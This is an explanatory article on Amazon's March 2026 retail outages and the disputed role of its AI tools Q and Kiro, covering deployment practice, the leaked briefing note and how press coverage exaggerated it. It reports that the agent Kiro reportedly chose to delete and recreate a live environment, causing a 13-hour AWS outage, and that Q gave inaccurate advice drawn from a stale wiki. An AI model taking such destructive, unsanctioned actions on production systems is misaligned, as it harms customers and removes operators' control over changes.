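# Amazon's March 2026 review of retail outages and the dispute over the role of AI tools

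## What was the meeting, and what led up to it?

On Tuesday 10 March 2026, Amazon's retail technology teams used their weekly operations meeting to examine a run of outages on the company's shopping site and app. The meeting became news because the Financial Times, citing internal emails and briefings, reported that Amazon had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a "trend of incidents". Rogelberg (2026) relayed the newspaper's account for Fortune in *‘Proceed with caution’*, which takes its headline from a comment by Elon Musk. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied that junior engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Nobody disputes that the outages happened, only how much AI tools had to do with them and what Amazon changed afterwards.

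The meeting is called "This Week in Stores Tech", or TWiST. "Stores" is Amazon's word for its retail business. Dave Treadwell is the senior vice president in charge of eCommerce Foundation, the group responsible for the retail site's infrastructure. Before the meeting, he told staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently" and promised a "deep dive" into some of the causes. CNBC published his note, and Stocktwits' *Amazon To Reportedly Tackle Outages Issue In Retail Tech Meeting* summarised the report. Press accounts called attendance mandatory, while Amazon called the meeting routine. Both can be right, because *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) described a regular weekly meeting that Amazon had repurposed for the outages.

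The retail site is a separate business from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies. AWS is Amazon's most profitable division. GeekWire reported in February 2026 that its latest quarterly revenue was $35.6 billion and its operating income was $12.5 billion. The two businesses are not fully separate technically, and Reuters noted that a major AWS outage in October 2025 also disrupted Amazon's own services. But Amazon said the March 2026 incidents were entirely within its retail infrastructure. Much of the suspicion about the March outages stems from an earlier incident inside AWS, in December 2025.

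### How a change reaches a large website

Amazon attributed one of the March outages to "a software code deployment", which means putting a new version of a program into service. In a June 2020 article, Clare Liguori, a principal engineer at AWS, described how Amazon deploys software. AWS (2021) attached the article to its comments to NIST, the US standards agency. Liguori's examples come from AWS teams, but the series in which the article first appeared covers the software behind both Amazon.com and AWS, according to AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020). Her account is therefore a fair guide to the retail side too, though retail teams in 2026 may have worked differently in detail.

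An engineer writes the change, and a teammate checks whether the code is correct, whether it has enough tests and whether the team could safely undo it. An automated pipeline then blocks any change the teammate hasn't approved. It compiles the code and runs unit tests, which check small pieces of the program with stand-ins for the other services it relies on. Next it installs the new version in several test environments and runs it there against real services. The last of these environments copies the live site as closely as possible.

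In production, the systems that customers use, the pipeline first installs the new version on "one box", typically a single machine that handles at most a tenth of the requests in its area. If errors or delays rise past a set threshold, the pipeline automatically rolls back to the previous version. If nothing goes wrong for at least an hour, it moves on to the other machines, usually replacing no more than a third of them at a time. The pipeline deploys to AWS's Regions (geographic clusters of data centres) in waves, starting with a Region that has little traffic, then a busy one, then several in parallel, and it waits at least 12 hours after the first wave. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every Region. Teams can shorten the waits for an urgent fix, but only after the organisation's most senior engineers have scrutinised it.

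Under this arrangement, human judgement is needed only once, at the review. After that, the process relies on automatic checks and a slow rollout. But an engineer or a piece of software with direct access to a live system can change it without going through any of these steps. AWS knew of this hazard and, in the same 2021 comments, advised government agencies to limit people's direct access as far as possible and to keep removing unused permissions.

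A configuration change alters a setting that a running program reads, without changing the program's code. The setting might be a limit on how many requests a service accepts, or a feature flag, which turns one function on or off. A retailer could use a code change to install a new method of estimating delivery dates and, a week later, a configuration change to switch it on for shoppers in Canada. Configuration changes are often easier to reverse. AWS tells its customers that if a newly enabled feature causes trouble, they can turn its flag off without rolling back the software. But a configuration change can do just as much harm before it is reversed, and Liguori wrote that for this reason Amazon's teams send configuration through the same safety steps as code.

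The distinction matters in the March dispute because "AI-written code" covers only code that an AI tool produced. The wider phrase "Gen-AI assisted change" also covers other ways a tool can be involved, such as suggesting a setting, running a command on a live system or giving an engineer bad advice. Denying that AI-written code was involved therefore doesn't rule out these other kinds of AI involvement.

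### The vocabulary of outages

Four more terms recur in the reports and in Amazon's replies. Blast radius is the most damage one failure could do. On a shopping site, a fault in the sign-in service, which every shopper uses, has a much larger blast radius than a fault in gift-wrapping options. Kang (2025), an architect at AWS, used the term to explain why engineers divide large systems into independent cells.

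The control plane is the part of a system that sets up and directs the rest, while the data plane does the work that customers see. At a retailer, a tool staff use to set the rules for delivery promises belongs to the control plane, and the servers that apply those rules when a shopper opens a product page belong to the data plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that control planes are usually more complicated and so statistically more likely to fail. A control plane can also send a wrong instruction to many healthy servers at once, so a single mistake there can have an unusually large blast radius.

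Severity levels rank incidents by the harm they do. On the software company Atlassian's published scale, level 1 means a service is down for all customers or customers have lost data, level 2 means a service is unavailable to some customers, and level 3 means a minor inconvenience. For an online shop, a checkout failure affecting every customer would be level 1, and slow-loading product reviews would be level 3. Amazon also reserves "Sev 1" for its worst incidents, which take down important systems, according to Roytburg.

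A contributing factor is a condition that helped an incident happen or spread, but was not necessarily its only or first cause. If an employee types a price of $1 instead of $100 and the site accepts it, the typo starts the incident, and the lack of a check on large price drops is a contributing factor. AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis*, a page of guidance for customers, asks teams to look for contributing factors as well as root causes, and warns against stopping at human error.

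Amazon reviews incidents through a procedure called Correction of Error (COE). AWS describes the steps in *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*. Once service is back, the team measures the harm to customers and the business and writes a timeline that begins with the first trigger, which may come well before anyone noticed a problem. It then asks why the incident happened, why that cause arose, and so on for about five rounds. In the worked example, the team traces an incident to an action, the action to a typing error, and the typing error to a command tool that could not check its input. The review ends with a list of repairs, each with an owner and a due date. The review is meant to fix systems, not assign blame, so a team that arrives at "human error" must ask why the error was possible.

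A blogger on software failures criticized the method, including its name, in Surfing Complexity's *Why I don’t like “Correction of Error”* (2025). The blogger argued that large systems always contain many undetected defects yet mostly stay up, so defects alone cannot explain an outage, and a review that looks for errors will miss how ordinary conditions combined to cause it. The blogger also warned that new restrictions can push engineers into workarounds that create new dangers. On this view, the question of whether the AI or the engineer caused an outage is poorly framed, since a tool's output, a person's decision and a missing check can all be necessary to the same failure.

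### Q, Kiro and the December incident

Two of Amazon's AI tools, Q and Kiro, come up in the coverage. Q is an assistant that engineers use to generate code, among other things. Kiro, which Amazon released in July 2025, is a coding tool that turns plain-English instructions into software. It is also "agentic", meaning that it can carry out a series of actions for a user, including changes to running systems, while a simpler assistant would only propose them.

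Amazon pressed its engineers to use Kiro. An internal memo in November 2025 made it the company's recommended AI development tool and ruled out support for additional outside products, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Treadwell, one of the memo's two signatories, called the retail teams to the deep dive four months later. Management also set a goal for 80 percent of developers to use AI tools for coding at least once a week, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which cites the Financial Times. Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* reports that the company later relented and gave its staff access to OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude.

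In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, stopped working in mainland China. The Financial Times broke the story on 20 February 2026. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Kiro make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of servers and settings on which a program runs. In the column *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS bills, identified the mechanism as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds such environments from a written template.

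Amazon published a rebuttal the same day, calling the event brief and "extremely limited" without saying how long it lasted. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and wrote that the interruption had affected one service in one of 39 Regions and that no customer had asked about it. Company representatives told reporters that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the employee in this case had "broader permissions than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Gizmodo added that Kiro would ordinarily need two people to approve its proposed changes.

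Amazon argues that the same faulty permissions would have let a person, or any other developer tool, do the same damage. This is convincing as a claim about permissions, and AWS's 2021 advice on removing unused access shows that the problem is older than AI agents. But it doesn't explain why a working environment was deleted. If the Financial Times's sources are right, the permissions made the deletion possible and Kiro chose it, so both contributed to the outage. A person with the same access might have chosen a less drastic repair, or hesitated before removing a live system. One senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. Amazon's internal review might settle the matter, but the company has not released it.

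The "outages" in that remark are plural because the newspaper also reported a second disruption involving an AI tool, which Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* identified as Amazon Q Developer. Amazon's rebuttal called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The denial covered only AWS. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place in another part of Amazon, but did not say which.

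After the December incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, so a second person has to agree before anyone touches a live system. Quinn doubted this would work, because it requires experienced reviewers and Amazon was cutting staff. By Roytburg's count, the company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Quinn gave no figures linking the cuts to any outage. His column helps explain why the retail outages drew so much attention two weeks after the rebuttal, since reporters and engineers had just watched Amazon argue in public over whether an AI tool or its user was at fault.

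### Timeline, December 2025 to 12 March 2026

- Mid-December 2025: AWS Cost Explorer fails in mainland China after engineers let Kiro make changes. The exact day is not public; AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) has 15 December as an approximation.
- 20 February 2026: The Financial Times reports the incident. Amazon answers with a post entitled "Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI".
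- Early March: Shoppers see wrong delivery estimates when they add goods to their carts, according to Carbon6, a vendor of software for Amazon sellers, which drew on Business Insider's account of internal documents.
- 5 March: The retail site suffers a six-hour outage in which shoppers cannot check out, see prices or open their accounts.
- 10 March: The Financial Times reports on the briefing note and the planned deep dive. CNBC gives the starting time of the TWiST meeting as 12:30 p.m. Eastern.
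- 11 March: Amazon publishes a second correction, this time about the retail incidents.
- 12 March: Fortune publishes Roytburg's article, which sets Amazon's denials beside CNBC's report that Treadwell had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

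## What did the Financial Times report, and what did the briefing note say?

The Financial Times published its article on the day of the meeting. *Elon Musk Says 'Proceed With Caution' As Amazon's AI Bites Back* (Jain, 2026) identifies the reporter as Rafe Rosner-Uddin. The article quoted two internal documents, a briefing note for the meeting and an email in which Treadwell told staff about it, and added the newspaper's own description of what had gone wrong. Many retellings mix the quotations with that description, which makes Amazon's internal view look more definite than the quoted words support.

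### The briefing note

According to Futurism, a technology news site, Amazon described in the note a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon also wrote that one "contributing factor" was "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards" were "not yet fully established".

The list included factors other than AI. Rogelberg wrote that the incidents also related to "other variables", and PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* presented the line on novel usage as one contributing factor. None of these three accounts identifies the other factors, so readers can't tell how many there were or where AI appeared on the list.

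Rogelberg dated the "trend" of incidents to the past few months. Roytburg and The HR Digest's *In the Faltering Era of AI, Amazon Conducts a “Deep Dive”* traced it to the third quarter of 2025, which began in July. Kiro also came out that July, but the timing is only weak evidence that new AI tools caused the incidents. Amazon began cutting thousands of corporate jobs in the same half-year, and the quoted passages don't give the number of incidents before and after July.

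"High blast radius" describes how far a fault spread, not how it started, so this part of the note is about the barriers that should have contained a fault. It would apply equally to incidents that didn't involve AI.

The phrase that made the news, "Gen-AI assisted changes", doesn't specify what share of the incidents involved AI tools or what the tools contributed. If there had been ten incidents, a manager could have used the phrase whether AI tools had a part in two of them or eight. An engineer might also have used an AI tool to draft most of a change and then introduced the mistake that caused the outage by hand.

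The line about safeguards is more specific, and it is mainly a criticism of Amazon's own procedures. Its author thought engineers were using AI in ways that the company had not finished writing rules for. That is close to Amazon's public position on the December incident in AWS, which it blamed on badly configured permissions. But Amazon insisted in its February 2026 rebuttal that any developer tool could have caused the same trouble, while in the note it singled out the use of generative AI as having got ahead of the safeguards.

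None of the quoted phrases mentions code, and "changes" and "usage" are broader terms. The references to coding come from the newspaper's description, or from other outlets' paraphrases of it. Futurism wrote that some of the outages were related to "AI coding tools", Rogelberg that some resulted from "AI coding features", and Jain that several were linked to "AI-assisted coding changes". The newspaper may have had good reasons for this reading, since engineers use such tools mainly for coding. But the reading is narrower than the note's language, and Amazon was responding to the narrower version when it denied that AI-written code was involved.

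The note, as reported, did not list the incidents for discussion, so outsiders can't match the AI factor to a particular failure. PC Gamer said that nobody outside knew which incidents the group had covered, and inferred a broad scope from Treadwell's general complaint about the site's availability. No quoted passage from the note links the six-hour outage of 5 March to an AI-assisted change, but a reader could easily infer that link because most retellings mention the outage close to the quotations about AI.

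### Treadwell's email

The email was an invitation to the meeting, where Treadwell promised to discuss "some short immediate term initiatives" besides the "deep dive", according to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*. The sentences that news outlets quote from the email concern the site's poor availability and the plan for the meeting, and don't mention AI.

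The reports disagree about where the Financial Times found the claim, denied by Amazon, that senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg and Tom's Hardware place it in the email, PC Gamer in the briefing note, and Futurism in Treadwell's remarks at the meeting. Futurism's account is hard to reconcile with the timing, because Amazon's comment to reporters for these stories was about what the meeting "will include".

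There is little reason to doubt that the documents are genuine. CNBC reported separately on Treadwell's message to staff, and Asianet Newsable's summary of that story added that he had justified the deep dive by the severity of the incidents. In its 11 March post, Amazon disputed the Financial Times's account of what caused the outages but did not call the note or the email a fabrication.

### The deleted bullet point

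The document for the meeting existed in at least two versions. The earlier one contained a bullet point about AI, which someone removed before the engineers met. Press accounts differ on which news organisation discovered this. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026), published the day after the meeting, and The HR Digest both credit CNBC. A day after the Tech Brew article, Roytburg wrote that the Financial Times had viewed both versions, but also credited CNBC with obtaining the internal documents.

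CNBC is the more likely source of the report about the deletion. Rogelberg, Futurism, PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware all retold the Financial Times article, and none of them mentions a deletion, which is a striking detail to leave out. This isn't conclusive, because Asianet Newsable's summary of CNBC's story, written before the meeting, doesn't mention a deletion either. CNBC would have had to report it later, and the Financial Times could also have added it in a later version. Which outlet reported it matters little for the dispute over AI, because all three accounts of the deletion agree that the reference was there and then disappeared.

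The reports are less clear about exactly what was removed. Tech Brew describes a memo urging attendance, which sounds like Treadwell's email, while Roytburg describes a document prepared for the meeting, which sounds like the briefing note. Tech Brew and The HR Digest mention a single bullet point that referred to "GenAI-assisted changes" and "GenAI tools". Roytburg attributes the admission about safeguards to the documents "as initially written", so that line may also have been removed.

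None of these accounts names the person who made the cut or gives a reason for it. Roytburg's opening suggests concealment, saying that the answer to why the site kept breaking was "buried in internal documents and then quickly deleted". This is plausible, because Amazon had publicly denied less than three weeks earlier that AI was to blame for the Cost Explorer incident, and a document meant for a large group of engineers could easily leak. But the cut could also have been ordinary editing. The bullet point made AI part of a trend, and a colleague may have pointed out that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, as Amazon later maintained.

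The deletion is consistent with both explanations, but it weakens the note as evidence of Amazon's settled opinion. At least one person involved in preparing the meeting thought AI-assisted changes belonged among the factors, and someone decided not to present that to the engineers. Even the first version was written for a discussion that had not yet happened, so it did not have the standing of a finished Correction of Error review.

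### Was the meeting mandatory?

Rogelberg called the meeting "mandatory", and *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* (Harvey, 2026), on the technology site eWeek, called it a "mandatory engineering meeting", but the more detailed accounts don't support the word. Tom's Hardware and Futurism both reported that attendance at TWiST was normally optional and that Treadwell had asked staff to come this time. Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* calls it a "regular operations meeting".

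Some engineers may have taken the request as an order because it came from a senior vice president. But Amazon had given a weekly meeting a more urgent agenda, and "mandatory meeting" wrongly suggests that it had called an emergency session. Treadwell's email and Amazon's comment to reporters both gave the subject as the site's availability, not AI.

Amazon, by contrast, told reporters that the review was "part of normal business". That is true of TWiST in general, but Amazon left out that Treadwell had specially asked people to attend and had told them that the site was doing badly. The review is most accurately described as a routine meeting with an unusual agenda and an unusual push for attendance.

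### How the story hardened

Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant and visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, also used the word "mandatory" in a widely noticed post on X. He wrote on 10 March that Amazon was holding "a mandatory meeting about AI breaking its systems". The post then summarises the briefing note, describing the incidents as "caused by" Gen-AI assisted changes that lacked established safeguards. Legal Insurrection, a conservative law and politics blog, embedded the post in its article *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*.

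In the wording that Futurism and Rogelberg relayed, the note listed AI-assisted changes as one feature of the incidents among others. The phrase "caused by" was Olejnik's own, and it presented those changes as the single cause. Olejnik's post also joined two separate passages by applying the note's remark about missing safeguards, which referred to "novel GenAI usage", to the AI-assisted changes.

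Elon Musk replied to the post the same day, "Proceed with caution". The reply contained no new information about Amazon, but both Jain and Rogelberg built articles around it. Jain's article is timestamped 12:31 p.m., with no time zone. If that is Eastern time, the article appeared one minute after the meeting was due to start, before the engineers could have reached any conclusion about the outages.

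Olejnik was more measured in an interview with Rogelberg. He said he opposed "speed for its own sake", not the deployment of AI, which he considered unstoppable. He worried that tools like Amazon's Q let engineers produce code faster than a company's checking and deployment processes can handle. This claim about how organisations adopt AI is much closer to the note's line about safeguards than his post was.

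Headlines went further, and two treated a leaked document as a public confession. PC Gamer's described Amazon as "owning up", and the aggregator Briefly's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business* shares passages with Futurism's article. Amazon had made no such confession and was publicly disputing the story. Harvey's headline, dated 12 March, said that "AI-written code" "keeps breaking" the website, although the article more carefully describes the incidents as "related to" AI-assisted changes. By then Amazon had already stated that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

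The HR Digest misreported Amazon's denial, writing that the company had told CNBC that one instance was linked to AI-written code. Amazon had acknowledged only that an AI tool was involved. The magazine also wrote that the outages had "officially" been linked to AI coding tools.

The most distorted version, a post on X of 12 March that Legal Insurrection embedded without correction, merged two unrelated events. It claimed that Kiro had deleted an entire production environment, causing a six-hour outage that lost Amazon millions of orders. The deletion was part of the December incident at AWS, and the six-hour outage was the retail outage of 5 March. Press coverage had made the events easy to confuse, since Futurism and PC Gamer both recounted the AWS incidents in their articles on the retail meeting. PC Gamer did warn against a similar mistake, noting that AI coding tools did not cause the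 large AWS outage of October 2025, which came from an error in the Domain Name System, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones.

Some outlets kept closer to the evidence. Retail Gazette wrote that internal discussions had reportedly examined *whether* AI-assisted development played a role. *Governing AI Agents*, a later article from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reported both the note and Amazon's denial. However, it said "Gen-AI assisted changes" meant "the use of AI in coding workflows", although the phrase could cover more than that.

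Amazon complained in its post that other media had repeated false claims even after the Financial Times corrected some of its assertions. Harvey's headline, published the next day, supports that complaint. But Amazon also said the original article suggested that "AI-written code caused several outages", which is a stronger claim than any of the quoted lines from the briefing note.

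## What went wrong in the outages of early March?

Public accounts give dates and details for two outages. On Monday 2 March shoppers saw wrong delivery times, and on Thursday 5 March many could not buy anything for about six hours. The Financial Times counted four serious incidents in one week, which leaves at least two undescribed. Amazon has explained how an AI tool was involved in one failure, but has not said which day it happened. The figures for lost orders come from internal Amazon documents that Business Insider described and other outlets relayed.

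### 2 March: wrong delivery times

Amazon showed customers incorrect delivery times at checkout on 2 March, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, which summarised Business Insider's article. The incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders across Amazon's national shopping sites. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives the same figures, but the magazine also relied on other outlets' reports of the internal documents, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

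A wrong delivery time can lose a sale even if every page loads. Someone who needs a birthday present by Friday will probably shop elsewhere if the checkout page promises it for the following Tuesday. If the promised date is too early, the order goes through but arrives later than the customer expected. NDTV doesn't report whether the delivery times were too early or too late, how long they were wrong, or what counted as an "error". There were about 13 errors for every lost order, so either most shoppers who met an error bought the item anyway, or one shopper could cause several errors, for instance by reloading the page.

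NDTV wrote that Q, Amazon's AI assistant, triggered the incident "in part". Unlike the quoted lines from the briefing note, this links a named tool to a dated outage, but it doesn't specify whether Q drafted part of a faulty change, gave an engineer wrong information or did something else. "In part" also implies that something else had to go wrong. Some retellings omitted that qualification, including one by OpenClaw AI, an anonymous blog, which called the incident "directly tied" to Q.

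### 5 March: six hours of failed checkouts

The outage of 5 March is much better documented because it happened in public. Complaints began just before 2 p.m. Eastern time, according to *Is Amazon down?*, which the Philadelphia station FOX 29 published during the outage. They peaked at about 22,000 on Downdetector, a website that collects user reports of problems with online services, and fell to fewer than 650 by 8:16 p.m., according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2026). That decline matches the six-hour duration reported in Retail Customer Experience's *Amazon website, app glitch impacts online customers* (2026) and most later accounts.

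Customers reported failed checkouts and payments, fluctuating prices, and app crashes. Some could not open product pages or their order histories, and others had trouble updating a shipping location. At least some pages were still loading for some people, since customers could see prices fluctuate, although Retail Customer Experience wrote that the site and app "went offline". The faults affected parts of the shop that do different jobs, which suggests that something they all depend on had failed, but Amazon has not named such a component.

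Amazon first apologised without giving a cause. Spokesperson Jennie Bryant also said that AWS was working normally, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Web Outage Strands Customers*. There was reason to suspect AWS that week, because it was still restoring data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that drone strikes had damaged. By the evening Amazon had fixed the problem and attributed it to "a software code deployment".

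According to NDTV's summary of Business Insider's report on the internal documents, someone deployed that change to production without using a formal process for documentation and approval. This is consistent with Amazon's public explanation but more embarrassing, because it involves a missing check as well as faulty software. Neither account identifies what was wrong with the change.

NDTV doesn't mention an AI tool in connection with 5 March. Amazon denied that AI-written code was involved in any of the incidents, and if that is accurate, the code deployed that day wasn't written by AI. But The Deep View, a newsletter, reported that outages "connected to AI-generated code" had caused Amazon to lose millions of orders. The reported figures don't support this. Of the 6.42 million orders that Amazon reportedly lost on the two days, 98 percent were lost on 5 March, and the other 2 percent were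 lost in the incident with a reported link to Q.

### How large were the losses on 5 March?

NDTV and Canadian Occupational Safety both put the losses on 5 March at 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times the figure for 2 March. Both took the number from reports of the same internal documents, and Amazon neither confirmed nor disputed it in its 11 March post. Lost orders can't be counted directly, so Amazon must have estimated the total, presumably by comparing the orders it received with the number it would expect on an ordinary Thursday. Neither outlet explains whether the estimate accounts for shoppers who came back later and bought the same thing. If it doesn't, the lasting loss was smaller than 6.3 million orders.

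The claim that North American orders fell by 99 percent is harder to confirm. OpenClaw AI gives that exact number but is a weak source. The best support comes from *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence on AI-assisted programming, which reports a "near-total drop" in North American orders. This is consistent with 99 percent but doesn't establish it. *Vibe Coding* did not measure orders itself, and it makes at least one mistake about the episode, giving "misconfigured access controls" as Amazon's answer to the March reports when Amazon gave that answer about the AWS incident in December.

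The 99 percent figure could describe the worst few minutes or the whole six hours. If orders fell by 99 percent for the full period, a loss of 6.3 million means Amazon would normally have taken about 6.4 million orders in that time, or slightly more than a million an hour. If the fall averaged 50 percent, the normal rate would be about twice as high. Complaints declined gradually, so it is unlikely that the site stayed at its lowest point until 8 p.m. The safest reading is that ordering in North America nearly stopped at some point during the afternoon.

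Orders could have fallen almost to zero while the site was still partly working, because shoppers who can browse but not pay place no orders. But if the internal estimate is even roughly right, Amazon badly understated the outage when it apologized to "some customers" who "may have temporarily experienced issues".

The Downdetector count doesn't measure the size of the outage. Reuters cautioned that the number of affected customers may differ from the number of reports, because the site counts only people who choose to complain there. The reported loss comes to about 286 orders for every complaint at the peak. The complaints are useful mainly for dating the start and end of the outage without relying on Amazon.

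### The outdated wiki page

Amazon has described only one failure that involved an AI tool. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems then let the mistake do more damage than they should have. Amazon has not said what the advice was or what the engineer changed.

Suppose a retailer's staff-edited wiki explains how to set the daily cut-off time for a warehouse. Orders placed before the cut-off leave the same day. The instructions are to enter the time in the warehouse's own time zone. A year later, another team rewrites the system so that it requires the time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), but nobody updates the page. The outdated instructions have caused no harm yet, and they may stay there for months.

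An engineer then asks an AI assistant how to set a 6 p.m. cut-off for a warehouse in Chicago. Such assistants often search a company's documents for relevant passages and base their answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant finds the old page and tells the engineer to enter 18:00. This advice matches the page but is wrong, because the system reads 18:00 as UTC, which is noon in Chicago in early March.

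The engineer enters the number, and every order placed in Chicago between noon and 6 p.m. now gets a delivery date that is a day too late. If the change applies to one warehouse, a limited number of shoppers see wrong dates until someone notices. But if the tool applies the same cut-off to every warehouse in the country at once, millions of people get wrong delivery estimates. The software could have prevented this by requiring the engineer to confirm the time zone, or by trying the new setting on one warehouse first.

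In this example the tool repeats an error that was already on the page. Amazon's wording also allows for a different failure, in which the page was incomplete and the tool filled the gap with incorrect information. Wharton's account is closer to the second version, describing a "wiki hallucination" and an agent that misinterpreted stale documentation. But Amazon didn't say that the tool had misread anything, and even an accurate summary of an outdated page would be wrong.

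The right repair depends on which version is true. Correcting the page would be enough if the tool repeated it accurately, but a tool that draws bad conclusions from incomplete pages will do so again with the next one. Amazon said it had addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, which doesn't settle the question. Wharton's more useful suggestion was to make AI agents cite up-to-date sources. This would help in either case, because the engineer could open the page and see its age.

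An engineer who read the outdated page without any AI tool could have made the same mistake. But a person who opens a wiki page can often see when it was last edited, and may find a colleague's warning. An AI assistant's answer can leave those signs out and present a guess as confidently as a fact, so it can make old documentation more dangerous even if it reports the contents accurately. Amazon hasn't disclosed what the engineer saw, so it's unclear whether this happened there.

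The engineer's role is equally uncertain. In a case study of the incidents, *Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) lists several explanations that fit the public facts: incomplete information, time pressure, trust in a source that sounded authoritative, a weak process, or a gap in the engineer's understanding of the system. Ginac's own theory is about the last of these, but he concedes that the public record doesn't show what the engineer knew. Amazon's label, "user error", therefore covers anything from carelessness to a reasonable decision based on bad information.

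### Was this the incident of 2 March?

The wiki failure probably caused the wrong delivery times on 2 March, but this is an inference. Amazon's post doesn't date the wiki failure, and NDTV's account of 2 March doesn't mention a wiki. However, Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, and the internal documents reportedly link Q to the incident of 2 March. If both are correct and refer to the same set of incidents, the wiki failure must have been the one on 2 March.

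The symptoms on 2 March also fit the wiki failure. An engineer who followed bad advice about a setting could easily cause wrong delivery estimates without breaking the rest of the site. The 5 March outage looks different, because Amazon blamed a code deployment and the failures affected far more than one type of information. If the wiki failure had happened on 5 March, two incidents would have involved AI, contrary to Amazon's count, unless the reported link between Q and the 2 March outage is wrong.

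The match could still be wrong. Amazon referred to outages "over the course of a week", and 2 March was eight days before the meeting, so its count may have started later. The internal documents may also define AI involvement more loosely than the public post does. A date from Amazon would resolve this and show how much damage the wiki failure did. If the match is right, bad advice from an AI tool contributed to the loss of about 120,000 orders.

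### Missing approvals and weak containment

The two dated incidents seem to have started differently, but in both, a mistake got past checks that should have stopped it or limited its effects. The reports describe weaknesses in how Amazon approved changes, limited their reach and repaired the damage. The evidence is strongest for the first two weaknesses.

NDTV's report leaves unclear whether the change on 5 March went live without formal approval because an engineer ignored the rule or because the deployment system accepted unapproved changes. The pipelines that Liguori described in 2020 block unreviewed changes, so this one must have reached production by another route or through a pipeline without that block. Amazon afterwards required engineers on critical systems to use an internal tool for documentation and approval, which suggests that they had not always used it before.

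The OpenClaw AI blog says more specifically that one operator could make a configuration change without anyone checking it. That would be a serious gap, but the blog also calls the cause a "code deployment" and provides no document to support either description. NDTV's term, "production change", could cover both.

Amazon conceded in its statement about the wiki failure that its own systems had let one engineering error spread too far. This admission is better evidence than any of the leaks because the company had no obvious reason to invent it. It is also consistent with the briefing note's complaint about incidents with a "high blast radius".

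The internal documents reportedly also described poorly guarded control planes, though the support for that detail is thin. This weakness would explain how an error spreads like this. In the warehouse example, the screen for entering cut-off times is part of the control plane, and a wrong entry there would reach servers that are working properly. Ordinary monitoring, which detects crashes, may miss the error because a server that quickly returns a delivery date of Tuesday instead of Monday looks fine. Besides a gradual rollout, the usual protections are rejecting implausible values and requiring a second person for changes with a wide reach.

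Slow repair of corrupted data is another reported weakness, though the evidence for it is equally thin. Rolling back a faulty program restores the old software but not the data that the faulty version overwrote. If it stored wrong delivery dates for ten million products, those dates remain after the rollback. Engineers have to work out which records are wrong and recalculate them without overwriting correct ones, which can take hours even if the fault lasted only ten minutes. Orders that customers placed in the meantime may need separate corrections.

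This could help explain why the 5 March outage lasted so long, since a simple rollback should take much less than six hours. But the engineers may also have spent most of the afternoon looking for the cause, or restored traffic slowly to avoid overloading the site. Amazon hasn't published a timeline detailed enough to show which of these happened.

NDTV also reported that AI tools let Amazon's engineers ship more code, which had caused problems for the company's traditional review process. NDTV doesn't connect this to the change that went out without approval on 5 March. A connection is plausible, because more changes mean more work for reviewers and more temptation to skip a step, but people were skipping approvals long before they had AI tools.

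### The other incidents

Roytburg and Retail Gazette, both citing the Financial Times, report four "high-severity" incidents. Roytburg also cites CNBC's report that Treadwell had written to staff about a string of Sev 1s. The four incidents may not all have been Sev 1s, since "high-severity" might also include incidents one level down. Amazon's public account refers only to "a few" outages, which is compatible with four.

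The 5 March outage was certainly one of the four incidents, since Roytburg names it. The 2 March incident falls in the same week if the week ran from Monday 2 March to Sunday 8 March, but not if it was the seven days before the meeting. So two or three of the four incidents have no public description, and their dates, symptoms, duration and cost are unknown.

It isn't surprising that the incidents went unnoticed, because shoppers don't see every important system. A failure in a tool that warehouses or sellers depend on could be just as urgent inside the company without producing thousands of complaints on Downdetector. Amazon said the incidents varied in impact and duration, so some may also have been short.

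Amazon says that none of these other incidents involved an AI tool and that all of them were "separate, unrelated operational issues". Outsiders can't check the first claim without knowing what the incidents were. The second is easier to accept, but incidents with unrelated triggers can still share a contributing factor. An unapproved deployment and bad advice are unrelated triggers, but in both cases Amazon lacked a check that would have limited the harm.

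Even less is known about the months before March. The Deep View wrote that outages linked to AI coding tools had emerged since the third quarter of 2025. NDTV, using the same Business Insider article, reported only that Treadwell had described a "trend of incidents" over that period. Neither names a retail site incident before March, so the public evidence for a trend of more than half a year is two outages three days apart.

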